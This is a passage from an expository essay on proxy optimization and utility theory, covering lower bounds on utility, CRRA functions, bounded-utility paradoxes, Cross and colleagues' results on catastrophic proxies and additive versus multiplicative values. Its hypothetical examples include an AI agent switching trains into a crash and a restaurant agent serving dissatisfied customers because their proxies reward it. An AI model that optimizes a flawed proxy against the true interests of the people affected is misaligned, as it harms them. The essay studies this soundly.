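The Inada conditions are also not established facts about production. Färe and Primont (2002), in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, prove that the full set conflicts with the economist Ronald Shephard's version of the law of diminishing returns. Shephard assumed that nobody can produce a given output efficiently with an unlimited amount of any input. Applying an Inada condition to utility is a further assumption that needs its own defence.

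### Three curves that all become vertical

The functions √y, ln y and −1/y all meet the Inada condition. Their marginal utilities are 1/(2√y), 1/y and 1/y², which all grow without limit as y approaches zero. But the total utility lost also depends on how much y is removed. If we repeatedly cut y tenfold, each cut removes a tenth as much as the one before. The total loss is infinite only if marginal utility grows fast enough to make up for these shrinking cuts.

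| Function | Change in slope with each tenfold cut | Amount of y removed, compared with the previous cut | Utility lost, compared with the previous cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| √y | About 3.2 times steeper | One tenth | About one third |
| ln y | 10 times steeper | One tenth | The same |
| −1/y | 100 times steeper | One tenth | 10 times as much |

For √y, the losses shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. For the other two they don't, so utility falls without limit.

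The running example shows how the outcomes differ. The world again starts at (20, 80) with 100 units to divide, and the optimizer increases x until y reaches its floor. The three utility functions use different scales, so we can compare numbers only within a column.

| Floor of y | Loss with √x + √y | Loss with ½ ln x + ½ ln y | Loss with −1/x − 1/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 2.54 | 9.95 |
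| 0.01 | 3.32 | 3.69 | 99.9 |
| 0.001 | 3.38 | 4.84 | 1,000 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.42 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

With square roots, utility falls from 13.42 to 10 as y reaches zero. With the logarithm, each tenfold cut in y near zero lowers utility by another 1.15. With −1/x − 1/y, each such cut multiplies the loss by about ten.

The Inada condition is relevant to the first column because it implies that the end point can't be optimal. With y at zero and plenty of x, moving a small amount back to y would always raise true utility, since the first bit of y is worth more per unit than the x it displaces. If the floor is zero, the condition guarantees a loss relative to the optimum in this example, but the loss need not be large.

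Whether a loss of utility has a limit depends partly on the scale, as the earlier conversion into equivalent budgets showed. But rescaling can't remove every difference between the three functions. With √x + √y, losing all of y reduces the equivalent budget by less than half, because the status quo is as good as an even split of 90 units and (100, 0) is as good as an even split of 50. With the other two functions, the equivalent budget approaches zero as y does.

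We can test for this difference by asking people whether they would rather have 100 units of x and almost no y, or half a unit of each. With square-root utility, the first option is much better. With logarithmic utility or −1/x − 1/y, the second is better if the first option's y is small enough.

### The dividing line in a common family of utility functions

Up to a change of scale, all three functions belong to a family economists call constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Its members have marginal utility y^(−θ), where the positive coefficient θ measures how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of what they have. The square root has θ = ½, the logarithm has θ = 1 and −1/y has θ = 2.

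For every function in the family, each tenfold cut in y makes the slope 10^θ times steeper and removes a tenth as much of y as the previous cut, so the loss is 10^(θ − 1) times the previous loss. If θ is less than 1, the losses shrink and utility has a lower bound. If θ is 1 or more, they stay the same or grow, and utility is unbounded below. All these functions meet the Inada condition, so meeting it doesn't establish whether utility is bounded below.

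The rule depends entirely on how utility behaves near zero, so a θ estimated from people's choices at higher levels may not be reliable there. Economists' estimates for income are often somewhat above 1, which would imply that utility falls without limit as income nears zero, but they come from people whose incomes are well above zero.

*Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* constructs a utility function that is identical to a CRRA function except at very small and very large amounts of consumption. The new function is bounded but still meets the Inada condition. The paper bounds utility because unbounded functions cause problems for dynamic programming, the standard method for solving models with CRRA utility.

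We can make a similar change to the running example, at the lower end only. We keep ½ ln y for y ≥ 1 and replace it with √y − 1 for y below 1. Both formulas have value 0 and slope ½ at y = 1, so they join smoothly. Marginal utility still grows without limit as y approaches zero, but the loss against the status quo now never exceeds 2.39. Choices among states with at least one unit of y can't reveal whether the original or the modified function is correct.

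### What concavity proves on the whole number line

The seemingly mild assumption of diminishing returns rules out a lower bound on utility when an attribute can take any value, positive or negative. If U is concave and strictly increasing in y over the whole number line, with the other attributes fixed, then U falls without limit as y decreases.

1. Pick any point a. The slope m of U at a must be positive, because a concave curve that is flat at a can never rise to the right of it.
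2. A concave curve never rises above its tangent lines, so U(y) ≤ U(a) + m(y − a) for every y.
3. As y goes to minus infinity, the right-hand side falls without limit. U lies below it and so must fall without limit too.

If the curve has a corner at a, any line that touches it there from above can replace the tangent. For example, the tangent to −e⁻ʸ at zero is y − 1. At y = −10, the tangent has fallen to −11 and the function to about −22,026.

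Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define U for every list of real numbers, so concavity, which they assume when they discuss remedies, is enough alone to rule out a lower bound. The argument for Proposition 1 is similar and uses the smallest sensitivity at the starting state as the slope of the tangent.

Linear functions are concave, so the proof also covers the example x + 2y, where maximizing y is harmless. Utility can therefore fall without limit in one direction without every proxy being harmful.

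For an attribute such as hours or trees, which can't be negative, the proof can follow the tangent line only down to y = 0, where the line is m × a below its height at a. Concavity therefore guarantees that losing the last a units lowers utility by at least m × a, but it sets no upper limit on the loss. For a = 1, this minimum is 0.5 for √y, which falls by 1, and 1 for ln y, which falls without limit. Both functions are concave, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether the loss is limited.

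### Turning zero into minus infinity

Theorem 2 concerns floors that fall towards minus infinity, but a change of variable connects it to quantities like hours and trees. Let s = ln y, so that y = eˢ. As y approaches zero, s goes to minus infinity.

| Floor of y | Floor of s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 0 | None |

If we also write r = ln x, the running example becomes

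true utility = ½r + ½s, with eʳ + eˢ ≤ 100.

Both functions now have a value for every pair of real numbers, as the theorem requires, and the compactness condition still holds. So with logarithmic utility, saying that the floor of s is low enough is the same as saying that y can get close enough to zero. An arbitrarily low floor on s requires only that an optimizer can reduce y to an arbitrarily small share of the resource. If y has no positive minimum, s has no floor, and a single world can produce an unlimited loss.

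Neth's example with the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 also has logarithmic utility. If we measure the attributes as X = 2ˣ and Y = 2ʸ, the constraint becomes X + Y ≤ 20, and true utility, x + y, is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of X and Y. The floors of zero on x and y become floors of one unit on X and Y. The starting point (2, 2) becomes (4, 4), which leaves 12 of the 20 units unused, and the optimizer ends at (19, 1). The optimizer does no harm because it has so many unused units to draw on and can't take the last unit of Y. If it could push Y below about 0.84, people would end up worse off than they began.

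The new variable s also gives another view of the CRRA rule. ln y becomes s, a straight line, and −1/y becomes −e⁻ˢ, which is concave. The tangent-line proof covers both, so both fall without limit as s decreases. But √y becomes e^(s/2), which is convex and levels off at zero. An attribute can therefore have diminishing returns in its ordinary units but increasing returns on a logarithmic scale. In the CRRA family, this happens exactly when θ is less than 1.

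### How low a real attribute can go

The shape of utility near zero matters only if the attribute can get there, which has to be checked for each attribute.

Some attributes have a positive physical minimum. Suppose y is the water in an aquifer, and no pump can reach the last part of it. With logarithmic utility in the running example, a minimum of 20 units prevents any loss against the status quo, and a minimum of 5 limits the loss to 0.61. But better technology can lower such a minimum. If better pumps lower it from 5 to 0.05, the loss rises to about 2.9.

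The resources needed to reduce y can also stop an optimizer before any physical limit does. In the original example, cutting y from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers logarithmic utility by 1.15 but raises x by only 0.09, so the optimizer gains nothing if the cut itself uses 0.09 units of resource. Suppose the last remnants of y are hard to find, and holding y down to a given amount uses 0.01/y units of resource. The optimizer then maximizes 100 − y − 0.01/y and stops at y = 0.1. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here, because below 0.1 a further cut in y uses more resource than it frees. But if better methods reduced the resource needed for removal a hundredfold, the optimizer would stop at y = 0.01.

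For other attributes, the dangerous level is well above zero. People need a certain amount of food to live, so cutting food to a tenth of normal may be as bad as cutting it to nothing. We can add a subsistence level to the running example by changing true utility to ½ ln x + ½ ln(y − 10), where y is food. Utility now falls without limit as y approaches 10.

A floor of 11 leaves people only one unit above subsistence. The loss against the status quo is 1.38, almost the same as with a floor of 1 in the original example. With a floor of 10.01, the loss is 3.67. Protection depends on the gap between the floor and the subsistence level, so a guarantee that y will stay above zero, or even above 9, gives no protection here.

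Average food can be above subsistence while half the population starves. For example, if half the people have 20 units each and the other half have 4, the average is 12. A floor on total food would not prevent such starvation. Each person's food would have to be a separate attribute in the model, with its own floor.

A logarithm may also be the wrong shape for subsistence. It is hard to see why someone's situation should become infinitely bad as their food falls toward the minimum they need to live. If a shortage kills them and death is a finite loss, utility drops by a fixed amount at y = 10. The marginal utility of food just above 10 doesn't indicate the size of that drop, and the drop violates the model's assumption that U is continuous.

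If a loss is irreversible, the omitted attribute may keep falling after the optimizer stops. Suppose y is a fish stock that can't recover once it falls below 5, and people switch the optimizer off after it has reduced the stock to 4. At (96, 4), the loss of logarithmic utility is 0.71, which seems tolerable. But if the remaining stock halves every year, utility falls by another 0.35 a year, and after ten years the total loss is about 4.2. For such a stock, the relevant floor is the level at which the decline ends, which may be zero even if the optimizer would never have taken the stock below 4.

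A fish stock consists of whole fish, so it can't shrink through ever smaller fractions. When the last fish dies, y is exactly zero and ln y is undefined. Anyone who uses the logarithm for such an attribute still has to decide how bad extinction is. If they assign it a finite utility, the loss is bounded, and the logarithm is only an approximation for stocks of a reasonable size.

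## Checking whether utility has a lower bound

If extinction has a finite utility and nothing else is worse, then true utility has a lower bound. The theorem on unlimited loss then does not apply, because the compactness condition it requires fails. Neth gives a short proof.

1. Suppose U never falls below some number m, and take m as the utility level.
2. Every state has a utility of at least m, so the states that reach this level and meet the resource constraint are simply all the states with C(s) ≤ 0.
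3. Since C is increasing, lowering an attribute in one of these states always gives another of them. We can keep doing this forever, so the set is unbounded and therefore not compact.

(The last step goes below the floors, which the compactness condition ignores.)

Neth thinks this makes compactness too strong a requirement, because a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His example replaces the true utility x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which stays between 0 and 1, and keeps the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so with floors of zero on x and y, maximizing x still leads to (4.25, 0) instead of the best state, (3.32, 3.32). The table shows the loss for people who start at (3, 3) as the floor on y falls.

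| Floor of y | x + y at the end | Loss if utility is x + y | Loss if utility is S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 0.012 |
| −5 | −0.68 | 6.68 | 0.661 |
| −10 | −5.68 | 11.68 | 0.994 |
| −100 | −95.68 | 101.68 | 0.998 |

With the S-shaped utility function, the loss can never exceed 0.998, because utility starts at 0.998 and cannot fall below zero. The optimizer can still destroy nearly all of that utility, so a lower bound limits the loss but does not ensure that it is small.

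Most of Theorem 2 still holds in this example. The proof that compactness makes optimization costly needs compactness only at the utility level being considered, and the S-shaped function meets the condition at every level between 0 and 1. So for any positive utility level, a low enough floor brings the outcome's utility below it. The condition fails only at levels of zero or less, which utility never reaches.

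Other bounded functions give more protection. In the earlier example, where each attribute has its own S-shaped curve and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 10, the best feasible utility is 1.67. As the floor of y falls without limit, maximizing x lowers utility to 0.91 and no further, because losing y removes only what y contributes. To judge a real case, we need to know both whether utility has a lower bound and how much of its range can be lost through one attribute.

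### The same ranking on two scales

The functions xy and ln x + ln y rank all pairs of positive amounts x and y in the same order, because ln x + ln y is the logarithm of xy. However, only xy has a lower bound, which is zero.

| State | xy | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 80) | 1,600 | 7.38 |
| (99, 1) | 99 | 4.60 |
| (99.99, 0.01) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (99.9999, 0.0001) | 0.01 | −4.61 |

Someone who always chose the better of two certain outcomes would make the same choices with either function, so we can't tell from those choices whether their utility has a lower bound. For the same reason, (99, 1) is worse than (20, 80) under both functions.

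We can tell the two functions apart by people's attitudes to risk, as we did with logarithmic utility and the equivalent budget. People whose utility has a lower bound will accept some fixed risk of disaster in return for a given improvement, however bad the disaster is. If their utility has no lower bound, they will refuse any given risk, even a tiny one, when the possible disaster is bad enough.

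Doubling both attributes quadruples xy, so someone with this utility function at (20, 80) would stake everything on an even chance of (40, 160), which seems odd. But rejecting xy for this reason does not show that utility must be logarithmic, because √(xy) ranks outcomes the same way, is also bounded below and does not make that bet better than staying at (20, 80).

Other evidence could help fix the scale, such as people's judgments about whether one loss is bigger than another, or the number of people each loss affects. But this evidence may not match people's attitudes to risk. A person could think every extra death is equally bad and still use a bounded utility function to choose between gambles.

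### Gambles that favour a bound

The main argument for bounded utility comes from the St Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, and it doubles with each additional flip. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the expected prize is infinite, although the actual prize is always finite.

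*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes the trouble this causes for Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. She owns a ticket for one such game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game and to add $100. The trip to meet the stranger costs $50, so Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have known from the start that the trip would leave her worse off.

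Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a list of cases, which may be infinitely long. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in some case with positive probability, then it must be better overall. People who violate this principle may pay to avoid information, or reject the advice of a better-informed friend who shares their goals.

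Losses cause the same trouble when utility has no lower bound. With logarithmic utility, we can produce any given loss by making y small enough. So there is a gamble that lowers utility by 2 with probability ½, by 4 with probability ¼, by 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. This gamble is worse than each of its possible outcomes. Russell and Isaacs show why such a gamble violates the principle. We can treat it as a mixture of its outcomes, or equally as a mixture of copies of itself. If it is worse than each outcome, the principle implies that it is worse than itself, which is impossible.

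A related argument starts from the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which derive probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms force utility to be bounded. Suppose utility has no upper bound. Let G be a St Petersburg gamble in units of utility, and let G′ be the same gamble with one prize improved. One axiom implies that if G is better than every possible prize in G′, then G is at least as good as G′. G is better than any single prize, so it is at least as good as G′. But improving a prize must make a gamble better, so G′ is better than G, which is a contradiction. The mirror image of this argument rules out utility with no lower bound.

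### Ways to avoid the bound

Wakker blames a different axiom, completeness, which requires people to rank all possible gambles. He proves a version of Savage's theorem that drops this requirement, keeps the other axioms and allows unbounded utility. It covers gambles with finite expected utility, including those whose utilities follow a normal distribution, but not gambles like the St Petersburg one. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) also gives axioms that allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes without requiring utility to be bounded. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* alters Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility, and everything that satisfied the old axioms still satisfies the new ones.

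Russell and Isaacs also assume completeness, so someone who leaves these gambles unranked can resist their argument. But that person then has no ranking to decide by when such a gamble comes up.

Bounded utility is enough to satisfy Russell and Isaacs's principle, but they don't conclude that utility has to be a bounded number, because preferences can also satisfy the principle if some goods are infinitely better than others. In their example, Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance, however small, of a trip to the aquarium. We can represent her preferences with two bounded numbers, the probability of the aquarium and the probability of the park, using the second only to break ties in the first.

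If people cared about y and x in this way, the smallest loss of y would outweigh any gain in x, even though both numbers have a lower bound. So a bounded scale does not by itself guarantee that every loss can be offset. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such preferences because no single continuous utility function can represent them.

### What a bound implies when things are already bad

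When utility is near a lower bound, further losses hardly reduce it. Suppose x + y has fallen to −10 in Neth's S-shaped example, and a gamble will either restore it to 6 or lower it to −100. Someone whose utility is x + y would need about an 85 percent chance of success to accept. With the S-shaped function, a 1 in 20,000 chance is enough, because there is almost no utility left to lose.

This indifference is most disturbing when the losses are other people's lives. Suppose the harm of N deaths is N/(N + 1 million), which never reaches 1. The first million deaths add 0.5 to the harm, but the tenth million adds only 0.009. By this measure, reducing the chance of the first million deaths by 2 percentage points is better than preventing the tenth million for certain.

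The same thing happens near an upper bound. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who objects that a person with bounded utility must at some point prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of bliss in the distant future. This objection assumes that the bar adds the same utility regardless of what happens later. Their Methuselah example does not need that assumption. Methuselah would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but bounded utility cannot represent them.

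Rejecting the bound has a cost as well. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of uncertain prospects must do at least one of three things:

- recommend giving up a certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain
- permit people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk
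- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C

Bounded utility leads to the second of these results, and unbounded utility to the first.

Intuition is a poor guide to whether utility has a lower bound. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than another group offered to save 2,000. They use it to question the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward. The same insensitivity to large numbers may also lead people to misjudge how much an extra million deaths should count. Russell and Isaacs end up unsure, and think it reasonable to be suspicious even of their own principle.

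A defender of bounded utility can reduce the problem by moving the bound further away. If we replace the 1 million in the formula for deaths with 1 trillion, the harm of each further death falls by less than 2 percent, even if everyone alive dies. The function is still bounded, but it is almost a straight line over all possible outcomes. So if we know only that utility has a lower bound, we know little about how much an optimizer could destroy.

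### Catastrophe on a scale from 0 to 1

Cross and colleagues avoid the dispute by studying bounded utility. In their model, an optimizer starts with a probability distribution over states of the world and shifts probability towards states with high proxy scores. As the optimizer's power grows without limit, the probability that the score is close to the highest possible value approaches 1.

For a utility level η below the highest true utility, a proxy is *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility is at most η in the limit, for every starting distribution and every optimizer. (Marklund and colleagues instead define η as a weight between two baselines.) A proxy is *catastrophic* if it is η-catastrophic with η equal to the lowest true utility of any state.

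A railway junction illustrates the case of a finite world. Two trains approach two switches that an AI agent controls. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three of the four states, but it gives the crash the highest score. If all states start out equally likely, one optimizer that fits the model gives each state a probability proportional to eᵏᵍ, where g is the proxy score and k is the optimizer's power. The result depends heavily on k.

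| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues suppose that designers can limit the share of states on which the proxy and true utility differ. If true utility varies between states and no state has a utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can stay within any limit that allows even one wrong state. The proof changes the proxy's score for the worst state to 1, which makes it the highest-scoring state. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and the designers would have to rule out an error in even one of them.

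Perfect states make it harder for a proxy to be catastrophic. If going straight had a true utility of 1, the crash would only tie with it in the proxy's scores, and some optimizers would go straight. To be catastrophic, the proxy would also have to lower the score of the perfect state. Cross and colleagues prove that if true utility takes at least three different values, the fewest states a catastrophic proxy can get wrong is one more than the number of perfect states. But a proxy that doesn't meet their definition can still be dangerous. In the tied case, the optimizer in the table would have an even chance of crashing.

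### Small errors in a continuous world

Even a very strict test of this kind can't exclude catastrophe in a continuous world. In such a world, a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box, and both true utility and the proxy are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The designers accept a proxy if its value at a randomly drawn state has a probability below β of differing from true utility by more than α. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass for any positive α and β, however small.

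Suppose a state is a single number x between 0 and 1, true utility is also x, and the designers sample all states evenly. They allow errors above 0.1 on less than 1 percent of states. A proxy can follow x closely and stay at or below 0.95 almost everywhere, but rise to 1 in a narrow spike at x = 0. It also needs a narrow dip to 0 elsewhere to cover the full range. If the spike and the dip together take up 0.9 percent of the line, the proxy passes the test, but a powerful enough optimizer still ends at x = 0, the state with the lowest true utility.

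The theorem depends on testing a random sample. If the proxy were within α of true utility at every state, the optimizer's chosen state would be at most 2α worse than the best one, because the proxy could be at most α too high at the chosen state and at most α too low at the best one. In the example, that would limit the loss to 0.2. But to confirm that the proxy is this accurate everywhere, the designers would have to check the states that a random sample almost never includes.

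### Proxies that include every attribute

The theorem by Cross and colleagues also concerns bounded utility. It covers proxies that increase in every attribute but may have the wrong trade-offs. An optimizer with such a proxy must end on the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient states, because from any other state it could improve its score by raising some attribute without lowering the others.

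This offers less protection than it seems to. For any point on the frontier, Cross and colleagues construct a continuous proxy that increases in every attribute and has its only maximum at that point. Such a proxy can therefore bring true utility as low as the worst point on the frontier. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

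The worst feasible state is usually worse than any point on the frontier. In the running example with both floors at 1, the worst points on the frontier are (99, 1) and (1, 99), but wasting nearly everything would lead to (1, 1), which is worse than either. If people have to use exactly 100 units, the worst point on the frontier is also the worst feasible state, because every feasible state is then on the frontier. More generally, an increasing proxy can be fully catastrophic for some increasing true utility only if the feasible set, including its edge, contains a state from which moving to any other feasible state raises some attribute and lowers another. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but "not terribly natural".

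All these results prove only that harmful proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a harmful proxy would require an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce. One could treat simpler functions as more likely, since there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small.

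## Checking whether attributes add up or depend on one another

How much utility an optimizer can destroy by neglecting one attribute depends on how the attributes combine. If true utility is a sum with one term for each attribute, losing an attribute removes only its own term, whereas in a product, a single factor at zero makes utility zero whatever the others are. Economists and decision theorists have worked out which preferences lead to each form.

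### When a ranking can be written as a sum

Utility is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute. The corresponding property of people's preferences is called *preferential independence*. A set of attributes has this property if people rank combinations within the set in the same order, whatever the levels of the attributes outside it.

Suppose someone cares about food, heating and blankets. They would give up an hour of heating for an extra meal if they had plenty of blankets, but would keep the heating if they had none. Food and heating are therefore not preferentially independent of blankets, so no additively separable function can represent this person's ranking.

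The standard theorem comes from Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013), first published in 1960. Suppose people can rank all combinations of attribute levels, their ranking is transitive and continuous, and at least three attributes affect it. If every set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, some additively separable function represents the ranking, and only its unit and zero point are arbitrary. The theorem needs three attributes because, with two, the condition applies only to single attributes, and a single attribute meets it automatically whenever more of that attribute is always better, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

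Ten attributes have 1,022 subsets to check, excluding the empty set and the full set. A theorem that W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 reduces the number of checks. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) explains that if two sets overlap without either containing the other, and both are preferentially independent of the attributes outside them, then so are their union, their intersection and the parts that belong to only one of them. For example, if food and heating are preferentially independent of the other attributes, and so are heating and blankets, then food and blankets must be too. For ten attributes, it is enough to check nine pairs that form a chain, such as the first and second, the second and third, and so on.

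Gorman's theorem requires strict separability, and *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails without it. A product is not strictly separable at zero. If utility is xy and y is zero, all amounts of x are equally good, so the usual ranking of x no longer holds.

*The Separability Theorems* (2017) warns that the published proofs also depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. Debreu's theorem, for instance, requires a ranking of every combination of attribute levels, including combinations that could never occur.

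### What gambles add

Debreu's theorem shows only that some additive function ranks riskless outcomes correctly, as ln x + ln y does for someone whose true utility is xy. Showing that true utility itself is additive requires conditions on how people choose between gambles.

A set of attributes is *utility independent* if people's preferences between gambles on those attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Keeney points out that this condition is stronger than preferential independence, because a certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result. If it holds for enough sets of attributes, utility must be either additive or multiplicative. Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook applies such results to practical decisions.

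The checks are manageable because Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) requires only as many assumptions as there are attributes, and each involves either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airport.

A further condition, indifference between certain pairs of gambles, makes utility additive. Suppose novelty and happiness can each be high (0.9) or low (0.1), and someone must choose between two coin flips. The first makes both attributes high or both low. The second makes one attribute high and the other low, with equal chances for each to be the high one. In both flips, each attribute has an even chance of being high. If utility is the average of the two attributes, both flips have an expected utility of 0.5. If it is their product, the first has 0.41 and the second only 0.09. Fishburn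 (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, calls this condition independence and proves that additivity follows from it.

"Multiplicative" doesn't have to mean that losing one attribute destroys everything. With each attribute's own utility uᵢ scaled from 0 to 1, and positive weights wᵢ, the general multiplicative form is

1 + kU = (1 + kw₁u₁)(1 + kw₂u₂) … (1 + kw_Lu_L).

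As k approaches zero, this becomes the weighted sum. The attributes are complements when k is positive, meaning each is worth more when the others are high, and substitutes when k is negative. The next table uses ten equally weighted attributes, with utility scaled to 1 when all ten are at their highest level.

| k | Utility with one attribute at 1 and nine at 0 | Utility with nine attributes at 1 and one at 0 |
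|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| 0 (sum) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Pure product | 0 | 0 |

Even when one of ten attributes alone is worth only a thousandth of the full set, the other nine together can still be worth half. So evidence that attributes depend strongly on one another doesn't show that losing one would eliminate all the value.

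### The most an omission can cost in a sum

Suppose true utility is a weighted sum, U = w₁u₁ + … + w_Lu_L, where each uᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. The proxy is the same sum with some terms omitted. We can then compare the optimizer's final state with any other feasible state, such as the status quo or the optimum.

1. The final state maximizes the proxy, so the included terms together are at least as high there as in the other state.
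2. If true utility is lower in the final state, the omitted terms must be responsible.
3. Each omitted term can be lower by at most its weight, so the total loss is at most the sum of the omitted weights.

This argument requires the proxy to have the right weights on the attributes it includes. Suppose two included attributes have true weights of 0.45 each, and the omitted one has a weight of 0.1. If the proxy puts almost all its weight on the first attribute, optimizing it could sacrifice both the second attribute and the omitted one, and the loss could approach 0.55.

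Suppose there are ten attributes, each with a weight of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.8, and the proxy omits one of them. The bound limits the loss to 0.1. Relative to the status quo, the loss can't exceed 0.08, because the omitted attribute starts at 0.8. The table compares the weighted sum with the product of the ten attributes.

| Omitted attribute | Each of the other nine | Weighted sum | Product |
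|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (status quo) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.116 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.785 | 0.046 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

When the omitted attribute reaches zero, the sum drops to 0.765 if the others rise to 0.85 and stays the same if they rise to about 0.89. The product is zero regardless of the others. If the omitted attribute falls only to 0.5, the same increases in the others raise both the sum and the product, so a floor well above zero removes most of the disagreement between the two functions.

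Partial repairs also have different effects under the two forms. If designers have left out two attributes and add one back, they can recover up to 0.1 of utility under the sum, but nothing under the product as long as the other omitted attribute is still at zero.

### Separability does not limit the loss by itself

This bound does not mean that additively separable utility protects people from unlimited loss. Proposition 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions for unlimited loss when utility is additively separable. Utility in the running example is also a sum, and the loss can be far greater than ½, the weight on ln y.

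The loss from omitted terms is bounded if each one starts at a finite value and can't fall below some finite minimum. The terms don't need an upper limit, as in √x + √y.

A product is less able to produce unlimited loss than a sum. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that if utility has no upper or lower bound, then either it is additive or people's preferences over some attributes reverse. For example, if utility is xy and y falls to −1, more x makes things worse. To prevent such reversals in the multiplicative form, every factor has to stay positive, so 1 + kU must stay positive too. If the attributes are complements, k is positive and utility can never fall below −1/k. (If they are substitutes, the bound is on the upper side instead, and the loss may still be unlimited.)

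So someone who thinks that values multiply in this way should expect an omission to cost everything, but not an unlimited amount.

### The claim that values multiply

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that leaving out one human value could ruin the future. One example is boredom, people's desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with nearly all human values except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Novelty would lower the proxy score, because it requires spending time on experiences that score below the best one.

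Another imagined mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It has the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that "a single blow and all value shatters".

Yudkowsky adds that not every single blow would destroy all value. True utility would then be something like novelty × consciousness × (a weighted sum of everything else). Losing music might remove only its weighted term from the sum, while losing consciousness would reduce the whole product to zero. The bound for sums still applies to attributes inside the brackets, so a designer would need to know which attributes are outside them. The essay gives examples but no method for identifying these attributes, and it leaves the full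 defence to Yudkowsky's many earlier posts.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* makes the same point with a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. In the additive example, getting nine of ten attributes right does give 90 percent of the value. But phone numbers work only as a whole because engineers designed them that way, so the analogy can't show that values do too. A street address with the wrong house number, by contrast, may still get you to the right street.

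Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future's value may be the product of fairly independent factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones could then be far from ideal because it lacks diversity, as could a world of diverse, happy, engineered drones because it lacks autonomy.

In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, and their figures correspond to five factors. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of five is only about 0.03. They take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, with a value of about 0.48, while a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034.

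A future is "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. In the model, which multiplies five factors to get a future's value, about 1.5 percent of futures meet that standard. If value were the average of the same factors, about 69 percent would. The model shows how much this share depends on multiplying the factors, but it isn't evidence that people's values do multiply.

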